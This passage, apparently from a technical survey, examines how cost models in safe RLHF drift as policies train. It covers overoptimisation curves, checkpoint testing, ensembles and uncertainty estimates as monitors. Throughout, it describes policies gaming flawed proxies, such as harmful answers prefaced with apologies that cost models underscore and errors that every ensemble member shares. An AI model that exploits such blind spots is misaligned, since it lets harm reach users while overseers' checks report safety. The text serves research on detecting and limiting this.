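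In general, let $e$ be the cost model's error on a response and $b(\pi)$ its average over the responses of policy $\pi$. Then

$$b(\pi_{\text{new}})-b(\pi_{\text{old}})=\operatorname{Cov}(w,e),\qquad w(y)=\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y)},$$

where the covariance runs over the old policy's responses. The average error falls when training favours responses whose harm the cost model underestimates, and the constraint rewards the policy for doing that.

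*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a case from ordinary RLHF in which a reward model gave high scores to responses containing apologies, and the policy apologised more and more until training collapsed. A cost model with a similar flaw would give low scores to harmful answers that begin with an apology.

### How proxy and true scores separate

Researchers usually measure how far a policy $\pi$ has moved from its starting point $\pi_0$ by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

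$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right],$$

averaged over prompts. It is zero for an unchanged policy. If the new policy gives each of its responses 20 times the probability that the old policy did, the KL is $\ln 20$, or about 3.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as this distance grows. Human labels were too expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of the human judges. Its "gold" scores labelled 100,000 comparisons, from which they trained smaller proxy reward models. They then trained policies against the proxies. The proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose, peaked and fell, a pattern they call overoptimisation. With $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ and fitted constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the gold score under reinforcement learning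 followed

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\ln d).$$

This curve peaks at $d^{*}=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ and returns to zero at $e\,d^{*}$. If the fit holds that far, a policy has lost all its gains when its KL reaches about 7.4 times the KL at the peak.

The equivalent result for a cost model would be an average cost score that keeps falling after true harm has begun to rise. However, the experiments measured the average quality of answers to ordinary instructions, which might not reveal a rise in rare harm. The policies were GPT-3 models, and Gao and colleagues warned that the trends might not hold for models that can deliberately manipulate the proxy.

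*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, with GPT-4's judgments used in place of gold scores.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) presents a model in which the largest possible gain grows like $\sqrt{\min(\ln M,\,K)}$, where $M$ is the number of labelled comparisons and $K$ is the KL. The useful KL therefore grows only with the logarithm of $M$, and doubling the labels adds at most about 0.7 to it. The predicted dependence on $M$ fitted the results well for proxies trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, although a plain $\ln M$ fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy. The experiments selected or reweighted samples from a fixed policy and did no reinforcement learning, but they suggest that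 labelling more of the starting policy's responses is a poor way to make longer training safe.

Labelling the newer policy's responses should help more. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues predicted that splitting the same distance into $k$ rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds $\beta d\ln k$ to the final gold score. A second round adds $0.69\,\beta d$, a third adds another $0.41\,\beta d$ and a fourth another $0.29\,\beta d$. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) later simulated such rounds, again with a gold model, and found a similar pattern. Overoptimisation shrank with each round, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds and some overoptimisation always remained.

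### The checkpoint test

To find out whether a cost model still works on the current policy, testers can repeat the measurement during training:

1. Save a copy of the policy, called a checkpoint, at regular intervals of KL from the original starting policy.
2. Give each checkpoint the same held-out prompts, plus new attacks written against that checkpoint, and draw fresh responses with the sampling settings used in training.
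3. Have people label a sample from each score band without knowing which checkpoint wrote what. Include some old responses that already have labels. The cost model's scores for these can't have changed, so any change in the labels means that the annotators' standards have moved.
4. Compute the average score minus label for each checkpoint, separately for harmful and harmless responses, and plot both against KL. The score here is the implied probability of harm, and the label is 0 or 1.
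5. Score every checkpoint's responses with every version of the cost model.

The reference point in the first step needs to be chosen carefully. Dai and colleagues penalised KL from the policy at the start of each round, so their training penalty restarted from zero in rounds two and three. A plot that measured KL the same way would leave out most of the policy's change since the start of round one.

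KL alone is also a poor warning sign. Gao and colleagues point out that a small, well-targeted change can alter a policy's behaviour a lot while KL stays small. The jump from 0.1% to 30% in the opening example needs a KL of only about 1.5. Best-of-$n$ sampling and reinforcement learning also reach the same gold score at very different KLs, so a safe KL found with one doesn't carry over to the other.

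The fifth step matters because both the cost model and the responses change between rounds. This table gives invented miss rates for each combination of the two. Developers train version 1 of the cost model on responses from the starting policy and use it to produce policy 1, then train version 2 on policy 1's responses, and so on.

| Cost model | Starting policy | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 |
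|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 5% | 22% | 34% | 41% |
| Version 2 | 7% | 9% | 21% | 30% |
| Version 3 | 8% | 10% | 12% | 24% |

Each row shows how changes in the policy affect one cost model, and each column shows how retraining the cost model affects its results on the same responses. A developer who tests each version only on the kind of responses it learned from will report that the three versions miss 5%, 9% and 12% of the harm. But testing each version on the policy it helped to produce shows whether the constraint was still working at the end of each round, and on those responses the versions miss 22%, 21% and 24%.

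*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes the repeated retraining of chat models in production, includes a table of this kind for reward models. Older versions were right on about 55–60% of later comparisons between single replies and 50–55% of those from interactive chats, where chance is 50%. A version trained on the December 2024 batch reached 74% and 67% on that batch, respectively. The labels record which reply people preferred, not which was harmful, but the speed of the decline suggests that reusing an old cost model is risky.

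Human labeling is too slow for constant monitoring. For monitoring between checkpoints, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends tracking the distribution of scores, disagreement among verifiers, and responses that have unusually high reward but that independent checks only weakly support. For a cost model, the equivalent of the last signal would be responses that have very low cost scores but that a separate safety classifier flags.

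### How much drift should stop training

The tolerable drift varies between systems because it depends on the gap between the limit and the highest true average cost the developer can accept. With a limit of −3, a developer who can accept a true average cost of −1 can tolerate an average underestimate of up to 2 points. Training should stop when the lower end of the confidence interval for the signed error reaches −2, so an estimate of −1.4 ± 0.5 passes and one of −1.7 ± 0.5 fails. A small labelling budget makes the interval wider, so training stops sooner.

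Rare harm needs its own limit because it barely changes the average. The share of all responses that are harmful and get past the cost model is the miss rate times the base rate. If the developer can tolerate one such response in 1,000, the miss rate can be as high as 5% when the policy's base rate is 2%, or 10% when it is 1%. Even within that limit, a sharp rise in the miss rate is a reason to pause, since training will tend to produce more of whatever the cost model misses.

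Enforcing these limits takes many labels. An 80% chance of detecting a rise in the miss rate from 5% to 15% requires about 140 harmful responses from each of the two checkpoints. At a base rate of 2.45%, a random sample would need about 5,700 labels per checkpoint to contain that many, so the test should sample by score band.

The developer should stop training if human-rated harm rises between two checkpoints while the average cost score falls, even if the changes are small, as long as they exceed sampling error. This pattern means the policy has gone past the peak of the overoptimisation curve. The developer can go back to the last checkpoint that passed the test, label responses from the later ones and retrain the cost model before continuing.

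*EvalStop* (2026) compares automatic stopping rules for RLHF runs. Stopping every run at a fixed point stopped 64.5% of the healthy ones. Stopping when the training loss levelled off caught 38.3% of the runs that were exploiting the reward model and stopped 24.7% of the healthy ones, because the loss levels off at a similar point in both kinds of run. The rule that used outside evaluations stopped 1.5% of healthy runs, and 98.3% of the runs it stopped were exploiting the reward model.

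A proof by Aouad and colleagues can help to decide how far apart the checkpoints should be. Although they apply it to rewards, the same steps work for a cost model's errors. If the errors on the starting policy's responses follow a bell curve with standard deviation $s$, the average error can move by at most

$$s\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}.$$

With $s=1.5$, the drift cannot reach 2 points until the KL reaches about 0.9, so the first check should come by then. Most policies will drift more slowly than this worst case. But the formula fails when errors are rare and large. In the opening example, $s$ is only 0.25, so the formula gives a maximum drift of 0.4 points at a KL of 1.5, while the actual drift was 2.4 points.

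### The three rounds of safe RLHF

The accuracy figures from safe RLHF's three rounds look at first like evidence of a cost model failing as the policy changed.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at labelling responses harmful or harmless | 95.62% | 84.54% | 85.88% |
| Accuracy at ranking pairs by harm | 74.47% | 76.07% | 74.17% |
| Policy that wrote the responses | Alpaca-7B | Round 1 policy | Round 2 policy |
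| Red-team prompts | No | Yes | Yes |
| Weight of the penalty on large scores | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Every row of the table changes between rounds. Each round had a new cost model and new test data, and the researchers also added red-team prompts and changed the training penalty in round two. The figures therefore don't show which of these changes caused the 11-point drop.

A change in the share of harmful responses in the test data is unlikely to explain the whole fall in accuracy. Such a change can lower accuracy by itself if the miss rate and the false alarm rate differ. But if about half the test responses in round one were harmful, an overall error rate of 4.38% means that neither rate was above about 9%, so a change in the share alone could not have pushed accuracy below about 91%. Responses that were harder to judge may also have contributed.

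Ranking accuracy hardly changed, which is consistent with a shift toward borderline cases. When two responses are both close to zero, a model can still order them correctly, but it will put more of them on the wrong side of zero. A cost model with a badly placed zero point could also produce this result, and only human labels on a common set of responses could distinguish between the two explanations.

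The larger problem is that the table doesn't show how well each cost model works on the policy it helped to produce. Each figure comes from testing a cost model on responses from the policy at the start of its round, the kind of response it learned from. The matching entries in the invented grid above are 5%, 9% and 12%. Dai and colleagues had people label the final policy's responses, so comparing those labels with the round three cost scores would provide the missing test for round three.

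### What a falling base rate does to flagged outputs

Precision and the false omission rate both fall with the base rate, even if the cost model's error rates stay the same. In safe RLHF, the base rate on the evaluation prompts fell from 53.08% for Alpaca-7B to 2.45% for the final policy. Assume that a cost model is right 86% of the time on harmful responses and 86% of the time on harmless ones, for both policies. If $\beta$ is the base rate, the precision (the share of flagged responses that are harmful) is

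$$\frac{0.86\,\beta}{0.86\,\beta+0.14\,(1-\beta)}.$$

Per 10,000 responses, this gives:

| | Alpaca-7B | Final policy |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses | 5,308 | 245 |
| Harmful and flagged | 4,565 | 211 |
| Harmless and flagged | 657 | 1,366 |
| Share of flagged responses that are harmful | 87% | 13% |
| Share of passed responses that are harmful | 15.6% | 0.4% |

The cost model is equally good in both columns, but a team that checked only flagged responses would conclude that it had become much worse, and a team that checked only passing responses would conclude that it had become excellent. The checkpoint test should therefore track the miss rate and the false alarm rate.

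The share of responses that the cost model flags also becomes a bad measure of progress. It equals $0.14+0.72\,\beta$, so it cannot fall below 14%. Cutting true harm from 2.45% to 1% would lower the flagged share only from 15.8% to 14.7%. At this stage most answers with positive scores are harmless, and much of the remaining training pressure would push the policy away from these harmless answers.

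The assumption of equal accuracy is only an illustration, because Dai and colleagues don't report accuracy separately for harmful and harmless responses. A final policy that mostly gives plain refusals might cause far fewer false alarms.

### Changed prompts and changed responses

Users can send unfamiliar prompts at any time, but training the policy mainly changes the responses. In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) tested the two kinds of change separately. They translated the prompts, the responses or both from English into French, Spanish and German for a reward model that chooses the better of two summaries. The table gives the averages over the three languages.

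| Prompts | Responses | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Translating the responses lowered accuracy more than three times as much as translating the prompts did, and it also made calibration worse, which translating the prompts did not. The same sensitivity to responses appears in the guard models whose ECE varied with the language model that wrote them.

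LeVine and colleagues also replaced, inserted or deleted random words. With a few changes, accuracy fell faster than the model's confidence, leaving it overconfident. With many changes, confidence also fell sharply, and calibration became better than on the original text. However, heavily scrambled summaries may no longer deserve their original labels, so the result for many changes means little. The overconfidence after a few changes is more worrying for training, because an updated policy still writes fluent text much like what the cost model has seen. A detector based on the reward model's own scores separated translated responses from English ones only moderately well, with an AUROC of 0.73.

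This early test covered one small reward model on summaries. Translation also changes text much more crudely than a few policy updates would, so the order of the effects is more informative than their size.

### Reusing old labels for a new policy

New human labels are expensive, and two methods from 2025 try to adapt a reward model without them. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, start from the point that a reward model fitted to the first policy's responses is the best fit for that policy only. Unless the model can represent human preferences exactly, even unlimited labels from the first policy won't make it the best fit for later ones. Their remedy is to retrain on the old comparisons, giving each the weight

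$$w=\frac{\pi_{\text{now}}(y_w)\,\pi_{\text{now}}(y_l)}{\pi_{0}(y_w)\,\pi_{0}(y_l)},$$

where $y_w$ and $y_l$ are the preferred and rejected responses. Comparisons between responses that the current policy is likelier to give count for more.

On a summarisation task with a model of 1 billion parameters, the share of summaries that beat a reference summary rose from 62.9% with ordinary training to 73.6% after two such corrections. The comparisons were scored with a gold reward model. In a separate single run, the share was 59.6% with ordinary training and 71.7% with the full method. Keeping the original reward model and only resetting the KL reference gave 67.5%, so about two thirds of the gain came without correcting the reward model.

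The correction was also very mild. Raw weights vary so much that Ackermann and colleagues raised them to the power 0.001, which reduces a ratio of a million to 1.014, and then smoothed them further. With weights so close to equal, some of the remaining gain may come from retraining the reward model, regardless of the weights. Retraining with equal weights would show how much.

A tester can use the raw weights to estimate the cost model's error on a new policy from old labels, but only if the policy has changed little. If the logarithms of the weights follow a bell curve, $n$ old labels are about as informative as $n\,e^{-2\,\mathrm{KL}}$ new ones. So 10,000 old labels are equivalent to about 1,350 new ones at a KL of 1, and to about 25 at a KL of 3.

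Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, use unlabelled responses from the new setting (the target) instead. Their method, DIAL, trains a reward model on labelled data from the original setting (the source) while a second component detects differences between the model's internal representations of source and target text. Training changes the representations to remove those differences, so that what the reward model learned from the source should also apply to the target. In the test most closely related to harm, DIAL used ten labelled pairs and 130,000 unlabelled examples from CValues, a dataset of safety preferences. Average accuracy over three choices of the ten pairs rose from 84.5% to 92.0%. The gain ranged from 3 to 11 points, and a model trained on target labels reached 100%.

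Unlabelled responses from a new checkpoint could serve as the target in the same way, but this is risky for a cost model when the base rate of harmful responses is falling. Suppose half the source responses are harmful and only 2% of the new policy's are. If DIAL made the two sets of representations identical, the cost scores would have the same distribution on both, and the model would flag about the same share of new responses as old ones. Cost scores have this problem because they have an absolute zero, while preference pairs avoid it because each contains one better and one worse response in either setting.

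### A calibration log kept during training

The most direct published example of testing a learned score throughout training is in mathematics. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, trained a small Qwen model for 100 steps with a reward equal to a judge's estimated probability that each answer was correct. They also checked all 25,600 answers against an answer key that was withheld from the judge and had no effect on training. This let them compare the reward with actual correctness at every step.

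The judge's expected calibration error (ECE) over the run was 0.074. A second judge, which used the same underlying model but took its probabilities from ordinary next-word predictions, had an ECE of 0.141 in its own run. The first judge's average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true accuracy for all 100 steps, so the policy did not learn to inflate it.

The result changed in a run on harder problems, which the starting model mostly failed. The judge gave answers an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, but only 17% were. It accepted 9–10% of wrong answers throughout the run, so the policy doesn't seem to have learned to fool it. Agnihotri and Kapoor attribute the error to their calibration data, which had a mix of difficulties and many more correct answers. A cost model calibrated on responses that are half harmful could overestimate harm in the same way once harmful responses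 become rare.

The log measures whether answers are correct, not whether they are harmful, and the company that built the better judge ran the study. In mathematics, every response can be checked against an answer key with almost no effort, but harm has no answer key, so people would have to label a sample of responses at each checkpoint to produce a similar log for a cost model. The run was also short, at 100 steps, and a policy trained for longer would have more chances to find the judge's mistakes.

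## Testing whether ensembles and uncertainty estimates catch the errors

People cannot label responses at every training step, so developers would benefit from an automatic sign that a cost score is unreliable. The most common sign is disagreement within an ensemble, a group of models trained for the same task. If several cost models give a response very different scores, at least one of them must be wrong. But they can agree on a wrong score, so a tester has to measure how often that happens.

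### Lack of data and human disagreement

A cost model may give a response a 50% probability of harm because people disagree about the response, such as an answer that lists dangerous drug combinations, or because the training data contains nothing similar, so the score is little more than a guess. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, call irreducible randomness in the labels aleatoric uncertainty and lack of knowledge epistemic uncertainty. Collecting more labels reduces only epistemic uncertainty.

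An ensemble can separate the two. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, gives the standard formula. If member $j$ of $m$ gives a probability of harm $p_j$, and $\bar p$ is the average, then

$$\bar p(1-\bar p)=\frac1m\sum_j(p_j-\bar p)^2+\frac1m\sum_j p_j(1-p_j).$$

The left side is the total uncertainty. The sum of squared gaps measures disagreement between the models, and the remaining term measures the uncertainty within each model. If every model gives 0.5, the total is 0.25 and none of it comes from disagreement. If half the models give 0.02 and half give 0.98, the total is again 0.25, but 0.23 of it comes from disagreement. Collecting labels for similar responses should help a lot in the second case but hardly at all in the first.

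### How the estimates work

The simplest way to build an ensemble is to train the same model several times with different random seeds, which change the last layer's starting weights and the order of the data. Gleave and Irving also gave each member a different random half of the comparisons. Full copies take a lot of compute, so in some ensembles the members share one network and each has its own small output layer, called a head. In others, each member has its own LoRA adapter, a small set of trainable weights added to a frozen model.

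Dropout needs only one model. It switches off a random part of the network's internal values each time the model scores a response, and the spread of the scores over repeated passes is the uncertainty estimate.

Distributional models return a range of possible scores instead of a single number. One version, the Bayesian linear head, treats the weights of the last layer as uncertain. If $z$ is the network's internal representation of the response, the uncertainty is $\sqrt{z^{\top}H^{-1}z}$, where the matrix $H$ summarises the training data. The value is large when $z$ points in a direction that the data barely covered. Other distributional models predict a mean and a variance for each response, and *RewardUQ* classes that variance as noise in the labels. A wide range therefore indicates unfamiliar text only if the model was built to measure lack of data.

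### Combining the scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to combine reward scores. A cautious rule lowers an uncertain reward, so for costs the signs have to change and caution raises the score. With member scores $C_1,\dots,C_m$, mean $\bar C$ and standard deviation $s$, the rules are

$$C_{\text{mean}}=\bar C,\qquad C_{\max}=\max_j C_j,\qquad C_k=\bar C+k\,s.$$

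Coste and colleagues used a multiple of the variance in place of $k\,s$. The table applies the cost versions to two harmful outputs. Output A has scores of −3, −2.5, 0.5, −3.5 and −1.5, with a standard deviation of 1.58. Output B has scores of −4.1, −3.9, −4.0, −4.2 and −3.8, with a standard deviation of 0.16.

| Rule | Output A | Output B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | −2.00, passes | −4.00, passes |
| Mean + 1 standard deviation | −0.42, passes | −3.84, passes |
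| Mean + 2 standard deviations | +1.16, flagged | −3.68, passes |
| Maximum | +0.50, flagged | −3.80, passes |

One ensemble member scored output A as harmful, so the stricter rules flag it. Flagging output B would take a $k$ above 25 because no member scored it as harmful. A $k$ that high would also flag a large share of harmless responses.

With five members, $k=2$ is always stricter than the maximum unless all the scores are identical, because no score in a group of five can be more than 1.79 standard deviations above the mean. This means $k=2$ can flag an output that every member passes. If the 0.5 in output A were −0.5, the maximum would pass the output, but $k=2$ would flag it with a score of +0.21.

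Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula. For costs it becomes

$$\tilde C=\beta\,\ln\!\Big(\frac1m\sum_j e^{C_j/\beta}\Big).$$

A large $\beta$ gives the mean and a $\beta$ near zero gives the maximum. If the scores follow a bell curve, the formula reduces to $\bar C+s^2/(2\beta)$, the variance rule. For output A and $\beta=1$, the full formula gives −0.90 and the variance rule gives −0.75. At $\beta=0.2$, the full formula gives +0.18 and the variance rule gives +4.25, far above the highest score any member gave. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance rule as the default for small ensembles, although they calculate that a variance estimated from five members has a relative error of about 71%.

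All these rules require the ensemble's members to share a zero point, which training on comparisons alone doesn't set. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out that an ensemble's minimum or median is meaningless without one. They add a small training penalty that pulls the scores in each pair toward zero. The sign terms in safe RLHF's loss should set the zero point better, because they tie it to human labels. Chittepu and colleagues train the cost models in high-confidence safe RLHF only on comparisons, so an ensemble of them would need a similar correction.

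### Why shared errors limit the benefit

Training selects responses with low scores, including harmful ones scored low by mistake, and an ensemble can reduce these errors. In the earlier example of 100 candidates with a true cost of +1, the lowest score from a single cost model averaged about −1.5. Averaging five models with independent errors raises it to about −0.1, and taking their maximum raises it to about +0.65, which correctly marks even the lowest-scoring candidate as harmful.

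But if the five models share half of their error variance, averaging them raises the lowest score only to about −0.9. In general, if each model's error has variance $v$ and any two errors have correlation $\rho$, the error of the average has variance

$$v\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{m}\right).$$

With $\rho=0.5$, five models reduce the variance as much as 1.7 independent ones would, and no number of models can do better than two independent ones. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) makes the same point about correlated judges, and adds that their disagreement gives no information about an error they all share. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that gains from training carry over to the true reward if the proxy is close enough to it on the starting model's responses. It explains that averaging helps by bringing the proxy closer to the true reward, but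 the error the models share limits how close averaging can bring it.

Correlations between pairs of models don't determine how often all the members of an ensemble fail together. Suppose three cost models each miss half of the harmful responses, with no correlation between any two. The share that all three miss could be anywhere from zero to a quarter. A tester should therefore report the joint miss rate, the share of harmful responses that every member scores at or below zero. Measuring it requires human labels for a random sample of the outputs that every member passes.

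### Testing the uncertainty estimate

A useful uncertainty estimate should be higher for wrong scores than for right ones. The tester can measure this with the AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen error has higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen correct verdict. Because false alarms can outnumber misses, the tester should compute it only on the outputs that pass, comparing the harmful ones with the harmless ones. Repeating the calculation with the cost score instead of the uncertainty gives a baseline, since outputs that score just below zero are already the obvious ones to doubt.

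Gleave and Irving ran an early test of this kind on reward models for summaries. They trained ensembles on labels from a reward model trained on more data, which let them measure each prediction's error exactly. The rank correlation between the members' disagreement and the error was 0.25 with three members and only 0.36 with 42. When they used disagreement to choose 4,096 comparisons for labelling, the resulting model was no more accurate than one trained on a random selection. The ensembles' average predictions were still reasonably well calibrated, so good calibration doesn't show that disagreement will find errors. Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too similar because they all started from the same pretrained model.

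*RewardUQ* later compared head ensembles, LoRA ensembles, dropout and the Bayesian head on models with up to 32 billion parameters, though only up to 4 billion for LoRA ensembles and dropout. Its ranking score rises with confident correct predictions and falls with confident wrong ones. The Bayesian head led in most settings, but a head ensemble beat it on one of the three training datasets. The model's size and initialisation affected the results more than the method did, and methods with a frozen network did much better when that network was already a reward model. The cost-model equivalent of a confident wrong prediction is a harmful output for which $\bar C+k\,s$ is still below zero, so the miss rate of that combining rule directly measures how often such errors occur.

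The next test counts the misses that remain after people review the most uncertain outputs. In the earlier score-band example, the cost model passed 99,500 outputs, including an estimated 90 of the 390 harmful ones. If people reviewed 2,000 passed outputs at random, they would find about two misses. If they drew the 2,000 at random from the band just below zero, they would find about 40 and cut the miss rate from 23% to 13%. If they instead chose the 2,000 by disagreement between five cost models, they would have to find more than 40 to justify the extra models. A tester who compared this method only with random review of all passed outputs could easily overrate it.

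*Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation* (Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues, 2021) ran a similar test on classifiers of toxic comments. The classifiers learned from Wikipedia discussions and then judged comments on news sites. Sending reviewers the comments with probabilities nearest 0.5, instead of those with the highest toxicity scores, helped more than any change of model. An ensemble of ten models was no better than a single model at identifying its own errors, scoring 0.348 on the news comments compared with 0.358 for the single model (higher is better). However, the paper ranked comments by $\bar p(1-\bar p)$, which mixes both kinds of uncertainty, so it didn't test disagreement alone. It also assumed that reviewers never make mistakes.

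In the hardest test, the tester removes every response labelled with one harm category, such as privacy violations, from the training data and retrains all the members of the ensemble. If the uncertainty estimate works, harmful responses in the withheld category should get higher uncertainty than familiar ones. The tester should also check harmless responses on the same topic, because if uncertainty rises on both, the estimate is detecting unfamiliar topics rather than harm. That would still be useful for choosing what to review. The most important result is the uncertainty on the withheld harmful responses that the ensemble passes, because a low value there means that the members share an error that the estimate doesn't flag.

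No published study appears to report this test for a cost model. *ProGuard* (2025) tests a guard model for text and images on harm categories outside its training, but it measures whether the model detects and describes the new category, not whether the model's uncertainty rises.

### What reward ensembles achieved in training

Coste and colleagues were the first to use ensembles against overoptimisation in RLHF for language models. They followed the design that replaces human judges with a gold reward model. The gold model had 7 billion parameters and the policy had 1.4 billion. Each ensemble had five proxy reward models that differed only in their random seeds. In half of the experiments, they flipped 25% of the training labels to imitate disagreement among annotators.

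When the system chose the best of up to 12,500 responses, ensembles improved the final gold score by about 30% over the average single proxy, and by about 75% with flipped labels. The mean rule showed overoptimisation when labels were flipped, but the minimum and variance rules showed none. Under reinforcement learning, the minimum and variance rules still needed a small penalty, weighted at 0.01, for drifting from the starting model. A single proxy needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably lowered its performance.

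Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion using human preference data. They pretrained five T5 models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each five times per task. The 25 reward models of each size for a given task had almost the same accuracy on familiar data, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. But when two models from different pretraining seeds each chose the best of 16 responses, they disagreed more than half the time on two of the tasks.

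On a summarisation task, an ensemble worked better when its models were pretrained separately. Summaries chosen by the average score of five such models beat the starting policy's summaries 90% of the time, according to a larger reward model. The figure was 87.3% for five models that shared their pretraining and 85.3% for a single model. This supports Gleave and Irving's suspicion, although the gains are modest.

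All the ensemble members shared some errors. After reinforcement learning with the ensemble, about 50% of assistant answers were in list format, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length when the goal was quality, and became shorter and left out numbers when the goal was factual accuracy. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the policy moves so far from the training data that all the members extrapolate in the same wrong direction. In safe RLHF, the equivalent would be a style of harmful answer that every cost model scores near −4, like output B.

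The two studies' results differ partly because of their labels. Randomly flipped labels contain no consistent preference for the ensemble members to learn, whereas human labels reflect slight tendencies, such as favoring longer summaries, which training can exaggerate. People who label harm may have similar tendencies, so the results from human data are probably the better guide for cost models.

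More recent work has not removed the problem. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten identical reward models on the same data and found that their scores for a single answer varied widely. They then trained 80 ordinary policies and 80 that were penalized more for drifting toward responses with uncertain rewards. The second group gave more consistent results. But the theory behind the method assumes that each reward error averages zero, which excludes any bias the reward models share.

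*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) used four evaluators from different model families to judge answers to school mathematics problems. The average reward rose more smoothly than with one evaluator, and accuracy improved at first. Later the policy exploited the average despite the different model families, and the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. One of the four evaluators was the policy itself, and the study used only the mean, so a more cautious rule for combining scores might have done better.

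*Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) found that disagreement among three reward models rose slightly, from 1.80 to 2.09, across three policies whose responses were progressively closer to the training data. If that held generally, disagreement would be a poor measure of unfamiliarity. But three policies would fall in this order by chance one time in six, and parts of the paper's explanation conflict with its measurements. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) combined ensemble disagreement with variation among annotators and reports up to 93.6% fewer cases of reward hacking, in simulated control tasks rather than language models.

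### Whether a cost ensemble is worth using

No published study appears to apply an ensemble to the harmfulness cost model in safe RLHF. The main successors to safe RLHF listed in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* change the constraint or the training procedure. The case for cost ensembles therefore rests on evidence about reward models. The constraint that Chittepu and colleagues place on the worst responses can't replace an ensemble, because it addresses differences between responses rather than differences between models scoring the same response.

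The computation an ensemble needs depends on how much its members share. Five full models need five times as much as one to score an output. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) found that one reward model with three heads did about as well as three full models. *UMM-RM* (2025), however, cites a comparison in which LoRA ensembles resisted reward hacking better than ensembles of heads. Sharing a network saves computation but probably makes the members more likely to make the same errors. Fine-tuning several existing language models would give more variety without the need to pretrain new ones.

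Extra refusals are a more serious drawback. If five models each flag 2% of harmless responses and miss 20% of harmful ones, and their errors are independent, the maximum rule flags 9.6% of harmless responses and misses only 0.03% of harmful ones. If their errors coincide completely, the rates stay at 2% and 20%. Real ensembles fall somewhere between, so catching more harmful responses tends to mean flagging more harmless ones.

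A cautious rule also tightens the limit. If the standard deviation between members averages 1 point, then $k=2$ adds 2 points to the average cost, so a limit of −3 on the combined score becomes a limit of −5 on the members' average. Refusals resemble one another, so the members will probably agree about them, and a policy could meet the tighter limit by refusing more often. The experiments by Pandit and colleagues suggest that too many false alarms can also make the policy less safe.

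Nobody seems to have measured how many refusals a cautious cost ensemble adds. To test this fairly, researchers could train one policy with the ensemble's mean cost and another with its maximum, adjust the cost limits until people judge the two policies equally harmful, and compare how often each refuses harmless requests.

Training against the ensemble also makes disagreement less useful for finding errors. Once the policy avoids responses that any member scores as harmful, most of the remaining harm is in responses that every member scores as safe. A test on the starting policy will therefore overstate how well disagreement finds errors later, and testers should repeat it on the trained policy.

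It may be better to keep one cost model out of training and use it as a monitor. When Eisenstein and colleagues selected responses with one reward model, models with different pretraining rated those responses significantly lower, while models with the same pretraining overrated them. A monitor built on a different language model could similarly catch answers that only the training model scores as safe. The two models may still make the same errors, as the safety judges did when they were nearly unanimous and wrong. Human annotators can start with the responses on which the two models differ, but they still need to label a random sample of those on which the models agree.

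## Measuring accuracy for each harm category

A cost model can catch nearly all harmful responses and still miss half of those in one category. Suppose a test contains 10,000 harmful responses, of which 9,800 belong to common categories and 200 to a rare one. If the cost model catches 95% of the common ones and 50% of the rare ones, it catches 9,410 in all. Its pooled recall, the share of all harmful responses it catches, is 94.1%. Its category-averaged recall, which gives the two groups equal weight, is 72.5%. Even if the model missed every rare response, its pooled recall would still be 93.1%.

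Pooled recall weights each category by its current share of harmful responses, and training changes those shares. If training removed every harmful response that the cost model catches and left the rest unchanged, 490 common and 100 rare ones would remain, and the rare category's share would rise from 2% to 17%. The category average counts a category with ten test responses as much as one with thousands, so chance results in the smallest categories can dominate it. The safest option is to report each category's recall along with the number of harmful responses it is based on.

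### How much data each category has

BeaverTails sorts harm into 14 categories. *PKU-SafeRLHF*, a later dataset from the same group, has 19 categories and about 265,000 labelled responses to 44,600 prompts. Both papers chart each category's share. Ji and colleagues say that child abuse and animal abuse are underrepresented in BeaverTails compared with categories such as violence. *PKU-SafeRLHF* also describes plans to add data for underrepresented categories, but the plans do not name those categories.

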